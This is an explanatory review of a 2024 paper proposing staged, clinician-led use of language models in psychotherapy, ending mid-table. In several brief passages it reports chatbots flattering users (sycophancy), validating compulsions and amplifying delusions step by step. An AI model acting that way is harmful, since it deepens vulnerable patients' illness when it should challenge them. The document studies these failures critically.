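# Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues on the responsible development of language models for psychotherapy

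## What the authors proposed and why they urged caution

*Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, by Stade, Stirman and colleagues, proposes how large language models should enter psychotherapy. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, such as those behind ChatGPT, that learns from large amounts of text to read and write language. The authors wanted these systems to start with small tasks for therapists, then to draft more of the treatment under a therapist's review, and to treat patients alone only if evidence showed that to be safe. They asked developers to begin with treatments that research already supports and to measure whether patients get better. The paper, published in *npj Mental Health Research* on 2 April 2024, is a perspective. The authors ran no experiment and collected no data, so their argument depends on the studies they cite and on their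 own judgment.

### Who wrote it and why

The ten authors are mostly psychologists and computer scientists. Elizabeth Stade, the first author, was a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania when the group released the first version of the paper, and then moved to Stanford. Shannon Wiltsey Stirman of Stanford and Robert DeRubeis of Pennsylvania are also psychologists, while Lyle Ungar of Pennsylvania and H. Andrew Schwartz of Stony Brook are computer scientists. Johannes Eichstaedt, the last author, is a Stanford psychologist who earned degrees in physics before his clinical training, according to Stanford University's profile *Johannes C. Eichstaedt*. He now co-directs an $11 million Stanford center for AI therapy, so he has a stake in the technology he warns about.

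The paper grew out of the World Well-Being Project, a consortium of psychologists and computer scientists that Eichstaedt co-founded in 2011. He told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the founders had wanted to estimate the well-being of counties and cities from social media posts. Members had therefore spent years applying language software to psychology before ChatGPT appeared.

In 2023 they posted a working paper on PsyArXiv, a site where psychologists share manuscripts before peer review. Its title, which Walsh (2023) gives in full in *Combating the gold rush-mentality in AI and mental health care*, was more assertive than the later one, with artificial intelligence that "will" change psychotherapy and a call for "psychologist-led" development. The journal version changed "will" to "could" and dropped "psychologist-led". In an early text of the abstract on Stanford HAI's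 pages, LLMs might "eventually fully automate" psychotherapy, but the 2024 text omits "fully". Cody Boland later joined the nine original authors.

Stanford HAI's *A Blueprint for Using AI in Psychotherapy* (2023) reported Eichstaedt's reasons for writing the paper. Mental health is a $100 billion market, and he feared that companies would rush to advertise solutions without due diligence. Venture capitalists had already contacted him wanting, in his words, to "throw an LLM at the problem and see if it sticks." The article called this a "gold-rush mentality." He also worried that many psychologists could not see what was coming, though he said he and his collaborators could. He wanted clinicians to take responsibility for the technology before it became too entrenched to influence, and he expected responsible integration to take decades.

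### Language models and psychotherapy

Developers first train an LLM to predict words in a very large body of text. This produces a fluent general-purpose model but doesn't specifically prepare it to treat patients. Developers can then adapt it in two main ways, prompting and fine-tuning. In prompting, they write instructions that the model receives along with the conversation, for example to help a depressed patient re-examine negative thoughts. They can also add a few sample exchanges by an expert in the treatment. None of this changes the underlying model. In fine-tuning, developers change the model itself by continuing its training on a more specialized dataset, such as therapy transcripts that experts have scored for quality.

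Stade and her co-authors suspected that prompting might suit therapy best, because real session transcripts are probably scarce in the text that LLMs learn from and privacy makes them hard to add. In that passage they call prompt engineering a "fine-tuning approach", though elsewhere they clearly distinguish the two. They use "clinical LLM" for any LLM that supports, supervises or delivers psychotherapy, whether a patient or a clinician uses it. They chose the term partly to avoid deciding when a program's work counts as psychotherapy.

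The authors mention earlier mental health chatbots such as Woebot, which targeted depression, and Tessa, which targeted eating problems. Both were rule-based, meaning that people wrote the replies in advance and the program chose among them by following fixed rules or a decision tree. A clinician could in principle read everything such a program might tell a patient. But these chatbots often failed when a user typed something their designers had not foreseen, and the authors thought this probably contributed to low use and high dropout. An LLM composes a new reply each time, so it can respond to nearly anything, but nobody can check all its replies beforehand.

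In psychotherapy, an evidence-based practice is a treatment or technique that research supports for a particular problem or population. Much of the paper concerns cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps patients change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. The authors' running example is CBT for insomnia (CBT-I), a structured treatment in which patients keep a sleep diary and follow a prescribed sleep schedule.

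### The argument for caution

Eichstaedt and colleagues assume, without citing a source, that mental health systems cannot treat everyone who needs help. But *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (Lilan, Mochama and colleagues, 2026) supports this assumption. It reports that 40 to 60 percent of people who need mental health care worldwide do not receive it, and over 80 percent in low-resource settings. High-income countries have about 67 specialized mental health workers per 100,000 people, while Kenya has about two. This shortage is a reason to expand care, but LLMs are only one way to do that. For example, the Kenyan program that Lilan and colleagues study trains young adults to lead groups in secondary schools, and randomized trials have found that it reduces depression and anxiety.

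The authors next claim that LLMs can imitate some of what therapists do, including assessment, teaching patients about their condition, and demonstrating techniques. They give sample outputs for these tasks and cite published work on an LLM that helped peer counselors express more empathy in text conversations. This is reasonable support for a modest claim, since a sample output shows only that a model can produce the right kind of text.

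The authors use a contrast from CBT to explain why an LLM's text might not help a patient. Suppose a patient believes that she is unlovable. An LLM can immediately write an alternative belief, such as that one relationship ended but her friends still call, and she may read it without changing her mind. In Socratic questioning, the therapist asks open questions, choosing each one based on the last answer, so that the patient tests the belief herself. In one of the paper's examples, a patient says she should have known that it wasn't safe to get into a car, and the therapist asks how she could have known. The authors wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether an LLM could question a patient in this way and change what she thinks. They inferred that a gap "likely exists" between simulating therapy skills and using them to relieve suffering. They cite no study that measured such a gap, so in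 2024 this was expert judgment.

Researchers have since tried to build the missing skill. Held (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, tested a tool in which one AI agent talks with the user while two others work out of the user's sight. One suggests improvements to the questioning, and the other tracks whether the user's belief is shifting. An earlier version with a single agent shows why the task is hard. After the user gave evidence for and against a belief, it sometimes asked for the same evidence again, so the conversation made no progress even though each question was reasonable by itself.

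Sixty-one adults used the newer version for four weeks, an average of about seven times each. Their symptoms fell slightly, by 0.30 standard deviations for depression and 0.28 for posttraumatic stress. The study had no control group, and many participants had mild symptoms to begin with, so the tool may have contributed little to the improvement. The study provides limited evidence that an LLM can hold a Socratic conversation, though some users still found the questions repetitive or the conversation shallow.

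Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Socratic Inquiry*, argue that therapy models mostly offer comfort and seldom ask the structured questions CBT requires. They cite an earlier finding that human therapists ask purposeful questions in over 64 percent of their utterances. They propose a separate planner that first chooses the kind of response (a question, reassurance, a suggestion) and then a type of Socratic question, before a language model writes the reply. The planner improved many of their scores for generated dialogue, but they tested it on dialogue data, so the results don't show whether a patient would benefit. Zhang and colleagues also cite the 2024 paper to support their claim that models fall back on reassurance, although that paper tested no models and treated Socratic questioning as an open problem.

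Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes a more recent comparison that supports the same conclusion. Researchers scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale for human therapists and found that it showed a great deal of empathy but applied CBT techniques inconsistently. So Eichstaedt and colleagues' guess about the gap has held up fairly well on technique, though trials with patients are a better test of it than ratings of transcripts.

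A bad meeting summary from an LLM wastes someone's time, but the authors warn that if a clinical LLM misjudges a patient, the consequences may include suicide or homicide. They concede that self-driving cars also put lives at risk, but they consider risk in psychotherapy harder to predict because it depends on a patient's history, social and cultural circumstances and unpredictable behavior. They cite earlier research on psychological treatments that caused harm. They also warn of damage to public trust, by analogy with the publicity that failures of other AI systems have attracted. The authors do not show how often a clinical LLM would make a fatal mistake, which nobody could have known in 2024, but the claim that such mistakes are possible needs little proof. Their warning is also in tension with their starting point, because people who cannot find a therapist have a reason to want these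 tools soon, and some of them are already at risk of suicide.

The least supported claim is that the people who build these products usually lack "clinical sensitivity and experience". The authors offer no survey of companies or development teams. Eichstaedt's encounters with venture capitalists fit the claim, but they are anecdotes. In a later paper, *Designing Clinical Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Psychological Practice*, Stade, Stirman and colleagues similarly write that LLMs have yet to show meaningful and lasting clinical change, partly because developers have drawn too little on clinical science. But Eichstaedt co-wrote that paper too, with much the same group, so it adds no independent confirmation. There are also exceptions, such as Socrates 2.0, for which clinical psychologists led the writing of the prompts.

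The authors conclude that clinicians must help direct development. Their best reason is that therapists learn in practice how to fit a treatment to a particular person and handle the unexpected. An engineer could build a chatbot from a published treatment manual, but the manual would not explain these things. Two months after the journal article, Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024) gave policymakers the same advice in *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy*. The advice may be sound, but it comes from psychologists and would give psychologists a larger role. Complaints about Socrates 2.0 also suggest that clinical involvement does not guarantee a good product.

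### What the authors hoped to gain

The authors expected language models to save clinicians time on notes and paperwork and to help patients with exercises between sessions. They had larger hopes for research, because psychotherapy has much room to improve, citing reviews which found that its effects are typically small and that many patients do not respond.

One hope was that LLMs could measure fidelity, the degree to which a therapist delivers a treatment as its designers intended. Researchers need to know this because a trial of CBT is uninformative if the therapists were doing something else. Usually an expert has to review and score sessions, which is slow and hard to do reliably. An LLM could read a transcript and rate whether the therapist used a technique and how skillfully. Older machine-learning systems were already doing parts of this job, which gave the authors some basis for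 optimism.

Lilan and colleagues tested automated ratings on noisy group sessions in Kenyan schools, held in a mixture of English, Kiswahili and Sheng. This was probably a harder setting than Eichstaedt and colleagues had in mind. Across 52 sessions, the tool agreed poorly with human supervisors on the main measure, scoring between −0.06 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It badly underrated how fully group leaders had covered the required content. On a second statistic, the tool did better for three of the six dimensions, agreeing with the supervisors' combined rating at 0.69 to 0.76. The supervisors agreed with each other at only 0.42 to 0.60, although a combined rating is easier to match than a single person's. Lilan and colleagues note that other teams have reached human-level reliability with individual CBT in English. Automated ratings therefore look achievable, but they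 will need to be checked in each new language and format.

The authors also wanted to find out what makes therapy work. Researchers could give an LLM a large archive of transcripts, together with records of how the patients fared, and use it to look for techniques that go with improvement. They might learn which parts of a treatment matter most, or whether the order matters. The authors insisted that clinicians be able to inspect whatever the model found, partly so that nobody would mistake an old technique under a new name for a discovery. An archive can only suggest causes, because therapists may use a certain technique mainly with patients who were going to recover anyway.

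Trials could distinguish between the two explanations, and the authors imagined very large ones. Each additional patient in a psychotherapy trial normally takes hours of a therapist's time. If an LLM did the screening, treatment and follow-up, the main limit would be the number of eligible people willing to take part. Stanford HAI's article describes trials that combine hundreds of interventions across up to hundreds of thousands of patients. Researchers could remove one component of a treatment at a time to see what difference it makes. They could also learn whether lasting change requires a human therapist, or whether the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between patient and therapist, can form with a machine. But these trials would need LLMs that treat patients without a clinician's direct oversight, and the authors had not decided whether psychotherapy should ever be automated to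 that degree.

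## The three stages from assistance to autonomy

Stade and colleagues describe how the use of LLMs in psychotherapy might progress from an assistive stage to a collaborative one and then to a fully autonomous one. With each stage, the clinician hands over more decisions, and the LLM takes on more abstract techniques and less standardized treatments.

| Stage | Who decides | Assessment | Techniques | Treatments |
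|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | The clinician, who hands over small tasks | Separate questionnaires that the therapist picks | Concrete, such as planning activities | Single components only |
| Collaborative | The LLM proposes; the clinician selects, changes or overrides | The LLM recommends measures and summarizes the results for review | Less concrete, such as planning exposures | Standardized treatments, such as CBT-I |
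| Fully autonomous | The LLM, without direct clinician oversight | Automatic, in the background during treatment | Also very abstract, such as Socratic questioning | Also unstructured ones, such as acceptance and commitment therapy |

A plan to take a walk on Tuesday is concrete, because the patient either takes the walk or doesn't. Exposure, in which patients face what they fear in planned steps, requires more judgment about how fast to go. Socratic questioning is even more abstract. Eichstaedt and colleagues also expected LLMs to manage treatments with a fixed protocol before looser ones such as acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches patients to accept painful thoughts and still act on what they value.

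Who makes the decisions is a better guide to a tool's stage than how difficult its task is. Socrates 2.0, for example, conducts Socratic dialogue, which Eichstaedt and colleagues place in the last stage, but it offers only that one technique and doesn't choose or deliver a course of treatment.

### Insomnia treatment at each stage

In the assistive stage, an LLM might chat with an insomnia patient to collect the past week's sleep diary, so that the therapist has it when the session starts. It might also draft session notes, summarize worksheets and teach patients basic facts about their condition.

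Suppose the diary shows that the patient spends eight hours a night in bed but sleeps for only five and a half. In the collaborative stage, the LLM would summarize the diary, explain the reasons for the two main methods of CBT-I and draft a sleep schedule. One method, sleep restriction, cuts the time in bed to roughly the time the patient sleeps, so the draft might set her bedtime at 1:00 a.m. and her wake time at 6:30. The other, stimulus control, has her use the bed only for sleep and leave it when she lies awake. The therapist would review the draft before discussing it with her. If he knows that she drives a delivery van, he might allow her more time in bed, because sleep restriction makes people sleepier at first.

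In the fully autonomous stage, the LLM would deliver the whole course over several sessions, and no therapist would adjust the content beforehand. The system itself would have to find out about the van and recognize why it matters.

Eichstaedt and colleagues name a different risk or burden for each stage. For assistive tools they list only the extra work of supervising the software, which seems to understate the risk of a tool that talks to patients. If the patient mentions during the diary chat that she sometimes hopes not to wake up, a summary of her sleeping hours could leave that out. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), a summary of an expert workshop, similarly notes that administrative and training tools can affect patients' outcomes and risk even though they aren't psychotherapy.

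Eichstaedt and colleagues warn that collaborative tools may save little time if their drafts need heavy correction, and that busy therapists may not check the drafts. They also warn that a fully autonomous LLM could miss critical information, such as suicide risk, or give inappropriate or harmful care.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

The authors compare the stages to automation in cars. An assistive LLM is like a lane departure warning or automatic emergency braking, which briefly helps a human driver. A collaborative LLM is like adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, where the car does much of the driving while a person watches and overrides it when necessary. A fully autonomous LLM is like a car that needs no human oversight.

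The analogy shows why the collaborative stage is difficult. A driver whose car has steered well for weeks may stop watching the road, and a therapist who has received fifty good drafts may stop reading them. The analogy fits the assistive stage less well, because automatic emergency braking acts without the driver's approval at the most dangerous moment of a drive, while an assistive LLM should do only low-risk work. The nearest clinical equivalent would be a system that detects a suicidal patient at night and responds before any clinician does. Eichstaedt and colleagues do suggest risk monitoring to cover nights and weekends, but it would be hard to call that low-risk.

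Their own point that clinical risk depends on context and unpredictable behavior also weakens the comparison. In one of their examples, a patient with posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is afraid to leave the house. Exposure would normally mean going out, but the patient lives in a high-crime neighborhood, so part of the fear is accurate. A car's sensors can detect most obstacles, but an LLM may never receive information about the neighborhood unless the patient brings it up or is asked about it.

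Car crashes are also easier to notice than most failures of therapy. A crash happens at a known time and place, and investigators can count crashes per mile driven. A suicide is just as visible, although it may be hard to tell what a particular conversation contributed. But many patients stop coming, or stay depressed for another year when a different treatment would have helped, and nobody records these outcomes as failures.

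Harm can also build up gradually. The University of Michigan's *AI and mental health* describes exchanges in which a chatbot amplifies a user's delusions "step by conversational step", so there may be no single message to blame. Fortune's *chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026) reports on tests by the company mpathic in which leading AI models struggled with indirect signs of suicide risk. A clinician may not see the signs either. Chatterjee's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports the death of a 29-year-old woman who had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist. Developers who waited for the equivalent of a crash would therefore learn about only some of the harm and would have to look for the rest, for example by following up patients who dropped out.

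### When the clinician's control is uncertain

Eichstaedt and colleagues count a chatbot as collaborative if a clinician monitors the conversation and can take it over. They compare this to guided self-help, in which patients work through a program with some support. The clinician has less control over the chatbot than over a drafted sleep schedule, which a therapist reads before the patient sees it. By the time a clinician objects to a chatbot's message, the patient has probably read it. The chatbot is still collaborative if the clinician follows the conversation closely enough to step in before the patient acts on bad advice, but this limits how many conversations one clinician can monitor.

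A commercial product shows how the supervision might loosen. In April, Grow Therapy (2026) announced an AI coach for its clients to use between therapy sessions, with safety features that licensed clinicians develop and monitor. In June, Grow Therapy said that screening systems route some of the coach's conversations to people for review. Unlike someone watching live, a reviewer who sees only flagged conversations can't interrupt if the software misses an indirect sign of suicide risk. The coach is in effect working alone in the conversations that nobody reviews.

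Unread drafts raise the same problem. In their policy brief, Stade and colleagues warned that patients could receive treatment that their therapist had no time to assess or tailor. The journal article suggests that this might happen because employers may give more patients to therapists who have AI assistance. Suppose that writing a sleep schedule takes fifteen minutes and checking an AI draft takes ten. The tool saves five minutes per patient, but a clinic that expects it to save fifteen will assign so many patients that the therapist has no time to check the drafts.

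A therapist who approves these schedules unread is collaborating in name only, because the collaborative stage depends on a clinician applying professional judgment to what the LLM proposes. The van driver gets the LLM's schedule of five and a half hours in bed without any review, as she would from a fully autonomous system. She may even be worse off than with an openly autonomous one, because she believes her therapist checked the schedule. The developer may also have tested the tool only as a source of drafts for experts to correct.

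A tool's stage therefore can't be determined from the software alone. The same program could be collaborative when therapists have time to review its drafts and autonomous when they are too busy. A clinic could check for this by recording how often therapists change the drafts and how long they spend on them. The authors propose research on how many cases a clinician can safely oversee, followed by published guidelines.

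### The order and pace of progress

In 2023, according to Stanford HAI, Eichstaedt considered it essential that engineers and therapists find and solve all the problems of one stage before moving to the next, so he expected the process to take decades. The 2024 paper is less strict. In it, he and his colleagues write that progress "may not be linear", and they expect some treatments to be ready sooner because they are simpler.

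The two positions are compatible if the rule applies to each treatment separately. An LLM for CBT-I could reach the collaborative stage while LLMs for patients with PTSD, chronic pain and a substance problem were still at the assistive stage. But Eichstaedt and colleagues don't spell this out or explain how anyone would know that all the problems had been solved. Read literally, their rule is stricter than the one for new drugs, which regulators approve despite known side effects.

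Eichstaedt and colleagues describe how one stage could prepare for another. Once an LLM reliably collects information about sleep, they find it more conceivable that it could evolve to do a full insomnia assessment, which includes ruling out other disorders such as narcolepsy. The experience would help, but collecting sleep diaries well is weak evidence of skill at diagnosis, so the full assessment would need its own test.

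Developers have not followed the three stages in order. *Introducing the CREATE Center* (2025), an announcement from the Stanford center Eichstaedt co-directs, acknowledges that others are already developing and testing fully automated interventions. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reports that Dartmouth's Therabot was the first generative AI mental health chatbot for which researchers published a trial with clinical results. Eichstaedt's estimate of decades was for responsible integration, so early trials don't refute it. Much work also remains. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey of LLMs in mental health, lists thirteen representative systems and marks only Therabot as validated with real patients.

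### Doubts about full autonomy

Stade and her co-authors doubted that an LLM could make good sense of a patient with several disorders who might also be suicidal and facing a court date and a medical procedure. They weren't sure it could keep patients engaged over time. They also listed skills that LLMs lacked, such as interpreting a fidget or an eye-roll, challenging a patient appropriately, repairing a damaged alliance and deciding when therapy should end.

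Newer models have eased some of these limits. The authors hoped that models combining text, images, audio and video would begin to fill the gaps, and such models are now in everyday use. They can receive a patient's tone of voice or facial expression, although they may still misinterpret it. In 2024 the authors also worried that an LLM might "forget" that a suicidal patient owned firearms, because it could hold only a limited amount of conversation. Models can now take in far more text at once.

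In their later paper on designing clinical LLMs, Stade and colleagues still list memory as a problem, along with a tendency to favor short-term helpfulness over the long-term goals of treatment. They also list sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct or challenge them, which a camera or a longer memory would not fix. The workshop summary from Stanford HAI gives the example of obsessive-compulsive disorder, where a chatbot that keeps validating the patient can reinforce the compulsions. In the sessions that Dolan described in August 2026, a chatbot struggled to fit its techniques to the individual, which suggests that the doubt about complex patients is still reasonable.

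MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) offers a more hopeful car analogy, calling today's LLMs the "Model T's" of psychological support, which safer and more capable systems are already replacing. This may well be right about the technology, but some of the doubts Eichstaedt and colleagues raise don't depend on how good the models are. For example, it is unclear who is liable if a fully autonomous system harms a patient, since no clinician was directing the treatment. The authors cite some evidence that people can form a therapeutic alliance with a chatbot, but they didn't know whether the bond would last or affect the patient's other relationships and social skills.

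Eichstaedt and colleagues also questioned whether full automation is a proper goal. The main argument for it is scale, because treatment that needs no clinician could reach the most people. They suggested that chatbots could be a cheap first step in stepped care, a system in which patients start with a light treatment and move to a more intensive one if the first doesn't help.

A contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* argues that the shortage of therapists doesn't justify this goal. The contributor writes that the money now going into AI clinicians, if it were free for other uses, could train "an army of mental health professionals" and rebuild community spaces. This is a fair challenge to public spending on AI therapy, but a weaker one to private investment, because investors who gave up on chatbots would not necessarily pay to train therapists.

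Whether automated care is justified probably depends on the patient. Automated CBT-I for someone who would otherwise get no treatment is much easier to defend than automated care for a suicidal person with several disorders. The authors were cautious and thought assistive or collaborative tools more appropriate in the short and medium term. But caution can also do harm. Stanford HAI's workshop summary warns that if a law bans therapists from using AI to deliver psychotherapy, people may turn to general-purpose chatbots instead. Those chatbots have less clinical oversight than the uses the law would block.

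### What the authors chose to build

Projects by Eichstaedt and his colleagues mostly keep a clinician in charge. Stanford HAI's *New Center to Drive AI Innovation in PTSD Treatment* (2025) describes the launch of CREATE, a center that Eichstaedt and Wiltsey Stirman direct, with $11.5 million in funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Eichstaedt said that LLMs were "not ready to act as stand-alone therapists" but had a lot of potential to support the people who provide care. The center is building four tools. Stanford CREATE describes them briefly, and the 2024 definitions suggest which stage each one belongs to.

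ImpleMentor is a chatbot that helps clinic teams plan how to adopt a new treatment, and TherapyTrainer lets therapists practice on simulated patients. Both are assistive at most, because neither is used to treat anyone. COACH-AI is collaborative, because the LLM suggests what to do in specific cases and the therapist decides. In 2024, the authors listed a decision aid of this kind among the long-term possibilities.

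Worksheet Helper is harder to assign to a stage. It looks assistive because its task is small and concrete: helping patients with their exercises between sessions. But if a patient reads its replies at home before any therapist sees them, the tool has more independence until then than one that drafts a sleep schedule.

TherapyTrainer is the furthest along. It teaches written exposure therapy, in which PTSD patients write about a traumatic event under a therapist's guidance. Stanford HAI's *To Practice PTSD Treatment, Therapists Are Using AI Patients* (2025) explains that therapists go through five mock sessions and get feedback from an AI consultant. One simulated patient is a combat veteran in his thirties, and the other is a middle-aged woman with a history of sexual trauma, partner violence and substance use. The team built the patients and the consultant by prompting OpenAI's GPT models,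 with help from experts in the treatment.

*TherapyTrainer* (Stade, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2025) reports three small rounds of development. Four clinicians and experts advised on the prototype, fourteen therapists tried it during a workshop, and six more gave structured interviews. The workshop results indicated that the tool was feasible and acceptable and might help therapists feel prepared. The study did not measure whether it improved their treatment of patients.

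Some therapists found it unnatural to type to a patient instead of speaking. A more serious complaint was that the AI consultant recommended skills from outside the treatment. For example, it suggested that patients use deep breathing to calm themselves, whereas written exposure therapy teaches them that distress fades by itself if they don't try to avoid it. Stade attributed this to the model's broad training on internet text. An expert would notice the mistake, but a therapist still learning the treatment might not. Collaborative tools carry the same risk, because a clinician's review protects patients only if the clinician knows enough to correct the draft.

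The team plans a randomized trial comparing the AI consultant with human psychologists on patients' outcomes and therapists' knowledge and confidence. Stanford CREATE's *Publications* lists papers on TherapyTrainer but none whose title names any of the other three tools. *About CREATE* commits the center to evaluating its tools against READI, a set of readiness criteria from the same group.

Two more recent statements of Eichstaedt's views fit this approach, as neither favors treatment without a clinician. In a talk abstract from his 2025–26 year as a visitor at the business school INSEAD, he wrote that LLMs may substantially expand access to care by "assisting in therapist training and therapy delivery". Undated notes on his interview with the podcast How Do We Manage summarize his view that phone apps may not be the best source of psychological advice but that AI could support mental health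 services.

Some of CREATE's planned work goes beyond helping therapists. In one project, researchers would study how chatbots could interact therapeutically with people at higher risk of suicide who are moving to a higher level of care. In another, called "Reimagining therapy", they would ask patients and clinicians what combination of treatments and tools they want as LLMs become more capable of providing care.

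## What must be shown before patients use a clinical LLM

Stade and colleagues want evidence that a clinical LLM is safe and helps patients before they rely on it. Their 2024 paper lists qualities such a system should have, most of them meant to prevent a particular harm.

### Harms and design requirements

The most serious harm comes from missing a sign that a patient may die or hurt someone. Eichstaedt and colleagues want clinical LLMs to detect suicidal and homicidal thoughts, child or elder abuse, and partner violence. They also call for mandated reporting, the legal duty to tell the authorities about suspected abuse, but they don't explain who would make the report if no clinician oversaw the system. In one proposal, the LLM would remind a clinician of duties such as the Tarasoff rule, which requires warning the intended victim when a patient makes a serious threat of violence.

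Detecting risk also requires remembering earlier conversations. A patient might mention a gun in March and hopelessness in September. Models can now process more text at once, but this only partly solves the problem, because a system must still have kept the first conversation and connect it to the second. Eichstaedt and colleagues suggested keeping notes in a searchable database that clinicians could inspect.

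To prevent harmful or unsuitable treatment, a clinical LLM should assess patients before and during treatment. Psychologists have an ethical duty to stop a treatment that isn't working and refer the patient elsewhere, and Eichstaedt and colleagues want clinical LLMs to do the same. This depends on good measurement. In *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) point out that researchers tested questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, a common depression measure, with fixed wording and order. A chatbot that rephrases the questions may get different answers, so Golden and Aboujaoude would treat its scores as provisional until studies compare the two formats.

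Eichstaedt and colleagues cite reports of chatbots whose language resembled depression or narcissism. They want clinical LLMs to "be healthy", which means developers must keep monitoring and correcting their behavior. They also ask for measures against bias, since a model may be less accurate for some groups than for others. For example, it might recognize suicidal language well in one dialect and poorly in another, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

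Eichstaedt and colleagues include empathy in their list, but with an upper limit. A clinical LLM probably needs some warmth, and perhaps humor, to keep patients involved, but a chatbot that seems human may also gain undue influence over them. They left the question of how much is appropriate to future research. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) suggests one way to study it. Developers of wellness apps would compare text, voice and avatar versions and look for any that increase over-reliance or seem more human than the product's purpose requires.

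Patients should also know that they are talking to an AI. Some mental health startups had already drawn criticism for using generative AI without telling users, and Eichstaedt and colleagues suggest labeling the AI clearly and perhaps repeatedly. Labeling protects consent and trust, but patients who know a chatbot is a machine can still come to depend on it.

### Why engagement is not improvement

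Engagement is how much and how long people use an application. Eichstaedt and colleagues consider it important because patients who quit after two days won't get enough treatment. But they oppose training an LLM to maximize engagement, since people can use an app for months without getting better, and a company may profit from the extra time. They compare such an LLM to YouTube's recommendations, which might keep users coming back without reducing anyone's suffering.

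Eichstaedt and colleagues give the example of exposure therapy, which has strong support as a treatment for anxiety but is rarely included in popular anxiety apps. They guess that developers expect users to dislike it, or fear legal trouble if an exercise goes badly or temporarily makes someone more anxious. This is indirect evidence, since developers might also leave exposure out because it is hard to deliver well through an app.

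Suppose a man avoids elevators. An app that leads him through calming exercises every evening may keep him as a user for a year while he continues to take the stairs. An app that has him ride an elevator may frighten him into quitting, or it may cure him, after which he deletes it. Usage would be higher for the first app even though he still avoids elevators, and the usage figures couldn't show whether he left the second app because he was frightened or because he was cured.

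Eichstaedt and colleagues want the LLM to recommend exposure first when it is the indicated treatment, even if it is unappealing to the patient, and then to offer alternatives they may accept more readily.

### The order of evaluation

Developers would first have to show that a clinical LLM causes no harm, or very little harm, outweighed by its benefits. Eichstaedt and colleagues compare this step to a phase I drug trial and name suicidality, self-harm and harm to others as the main things to measure.

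Early trials are usually small, so they can miss rare failures. If a system failed dangerously with one patient in 1,000, a study of 100 patients would have about a 90 percent chance of recording no such failure. In their June 2024 policy brief, Stade and colleagues therefore added a useful request that developers and clinicians systematically collect data on adverse events, including unexpected behavior by the LLM and failures to detect high-risk situations.

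The next questions are whether the tool is feasible to use, whether patients and therapists accept it, and whether it works. Eichstaedt and colleagues want it compared directly with standard treatments on outcomes such as symptoms, impairment and relapse. They would also record cost and therapists' efficiency and burnout. Outperforming a waiting list is easier, but it shows only that the tool is better than waiting. That may be enough for a patient who has no other care available, but it can't justify replacing a therapist.

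Published research often provides much less evidence than patient use requires. In *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 papers from an archive of computational linguistics research. Half relied only on standard technical scores, such as accuracy or how closely generated text matches a reference text. About half included no human evaluation. H. Andrew Schwartz co-wrote both this review and the 2024 proposal, so the two are not fully independent. Many of the papers didn't describe tools ready for patients, so it would be unreasonable to expect a clinical trial from each, but the technical scores still can't support a claim that patients will improve. For example, Arnaout and colleagues note that an automatic summary may agree with an expert's yet omit something critical to safety.

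### How many mistakes are acceptable

Eichstaedt and colleagues also ask for "commonsense" evaluation that grades errors by severity. Getting the name of a patient's partner wrong would be tolerable, but missing a mention of suicidality would be "unacceptable". They also argue against holding LLMs to a standard of perfection that humans don't meet. These two demands can conflict, because clinicians also miss signs of suicidality.

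Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients mention suicidal thoughts, and that clinicians miss 10 of them while an LLM misses 6. A standard that allows no misses would disqualify the LLM, but clinicians would fail it too. Using clinicians instead of the LLM would leave four more patients undetected.

The totals aren't enough to decide the question either. The clinicians may have missed only vague remarks, while two of the six patients the LLM missed had described a suicide plan. The LLM may also have flagged 200 patients who weren't suicidal, so someone would have to check 244 alerts to find 44 people. And if only two patients were missed by both the clinicians and the LLM, using them together would catch 48 of the 50, which favors the collaborative stage over either one alone.

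"Unacceptable" is best read as marking the gravest class of error. Developers would have to investigate every missed disclosure and try to prevent the next, but a system wouldn't be banned for one miss if it did better than the care patients would otherwise get. There is still a case for being stricter with software than with clinicians, because a flaw in a widely used model can affect everyone who describes distress in a similar way, while a clinician's blind spot affects only their own patients. Eichstaedt and colleagues set no maximum rate of missed disclosures, so a clinic or regulator would have to choose one.

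### What clinicians would do

Eichstaedt and colleagues give clinicians a large part in development, though mostly as collaborators. Clinicians would test new applications for risks, help the applications handle complicated patients, and see that developers build and introduce them ethically. They would check whether the treatment itself causes harm, for example when a chatbot reinforces habits that keep a patient ill. Clinicians could also write prompts and sample exchanges, or rate therapy transcripts for training. They would advise on whether to use real patient data and make sure patients had consented.

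Eichstaedt and colleagues expect clinicians to gain a working knowledge of LLMs and engineers to gain a working knowledge of therapy. They suggest joint conferences and imagine a new field called "computational behavioral health". Early on, clinicians would also ask their patients what they think of the LLM, to learn which patients accept it and for what purposes.

The paper does not set out a licensing scheme for clinical LLMs or give clinicians a veto over their release. If a company's psychologist wanted to add exposure exercises and its product manager feared losing users, the proposal would provide no way to settle the disagreement. The paper's influence therefore depends on companies choosing to follow it, or on buyers and policymakers demanding evidence.

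### READI and the depression chatbot

Stade, Eichstaedt and colleagues developed the Readiness Evaluation for AI-Mental Health Deployment and Implementation (READI) to help with such decisions. Their paper describes a narrative review of existing frameworks from mental health, healthcare and AI. The frameworks often overlapped on matters such as safety and privacy, but the reviewers found none well enough suited to AI in mental health. The final version of the paper appeared in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*.

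The policy brief explains READI's six criteria and applies some of them to an imaginary chatbot for depression.

| Criterion | What the application should do | The depression chatbot |
|---|---|---|
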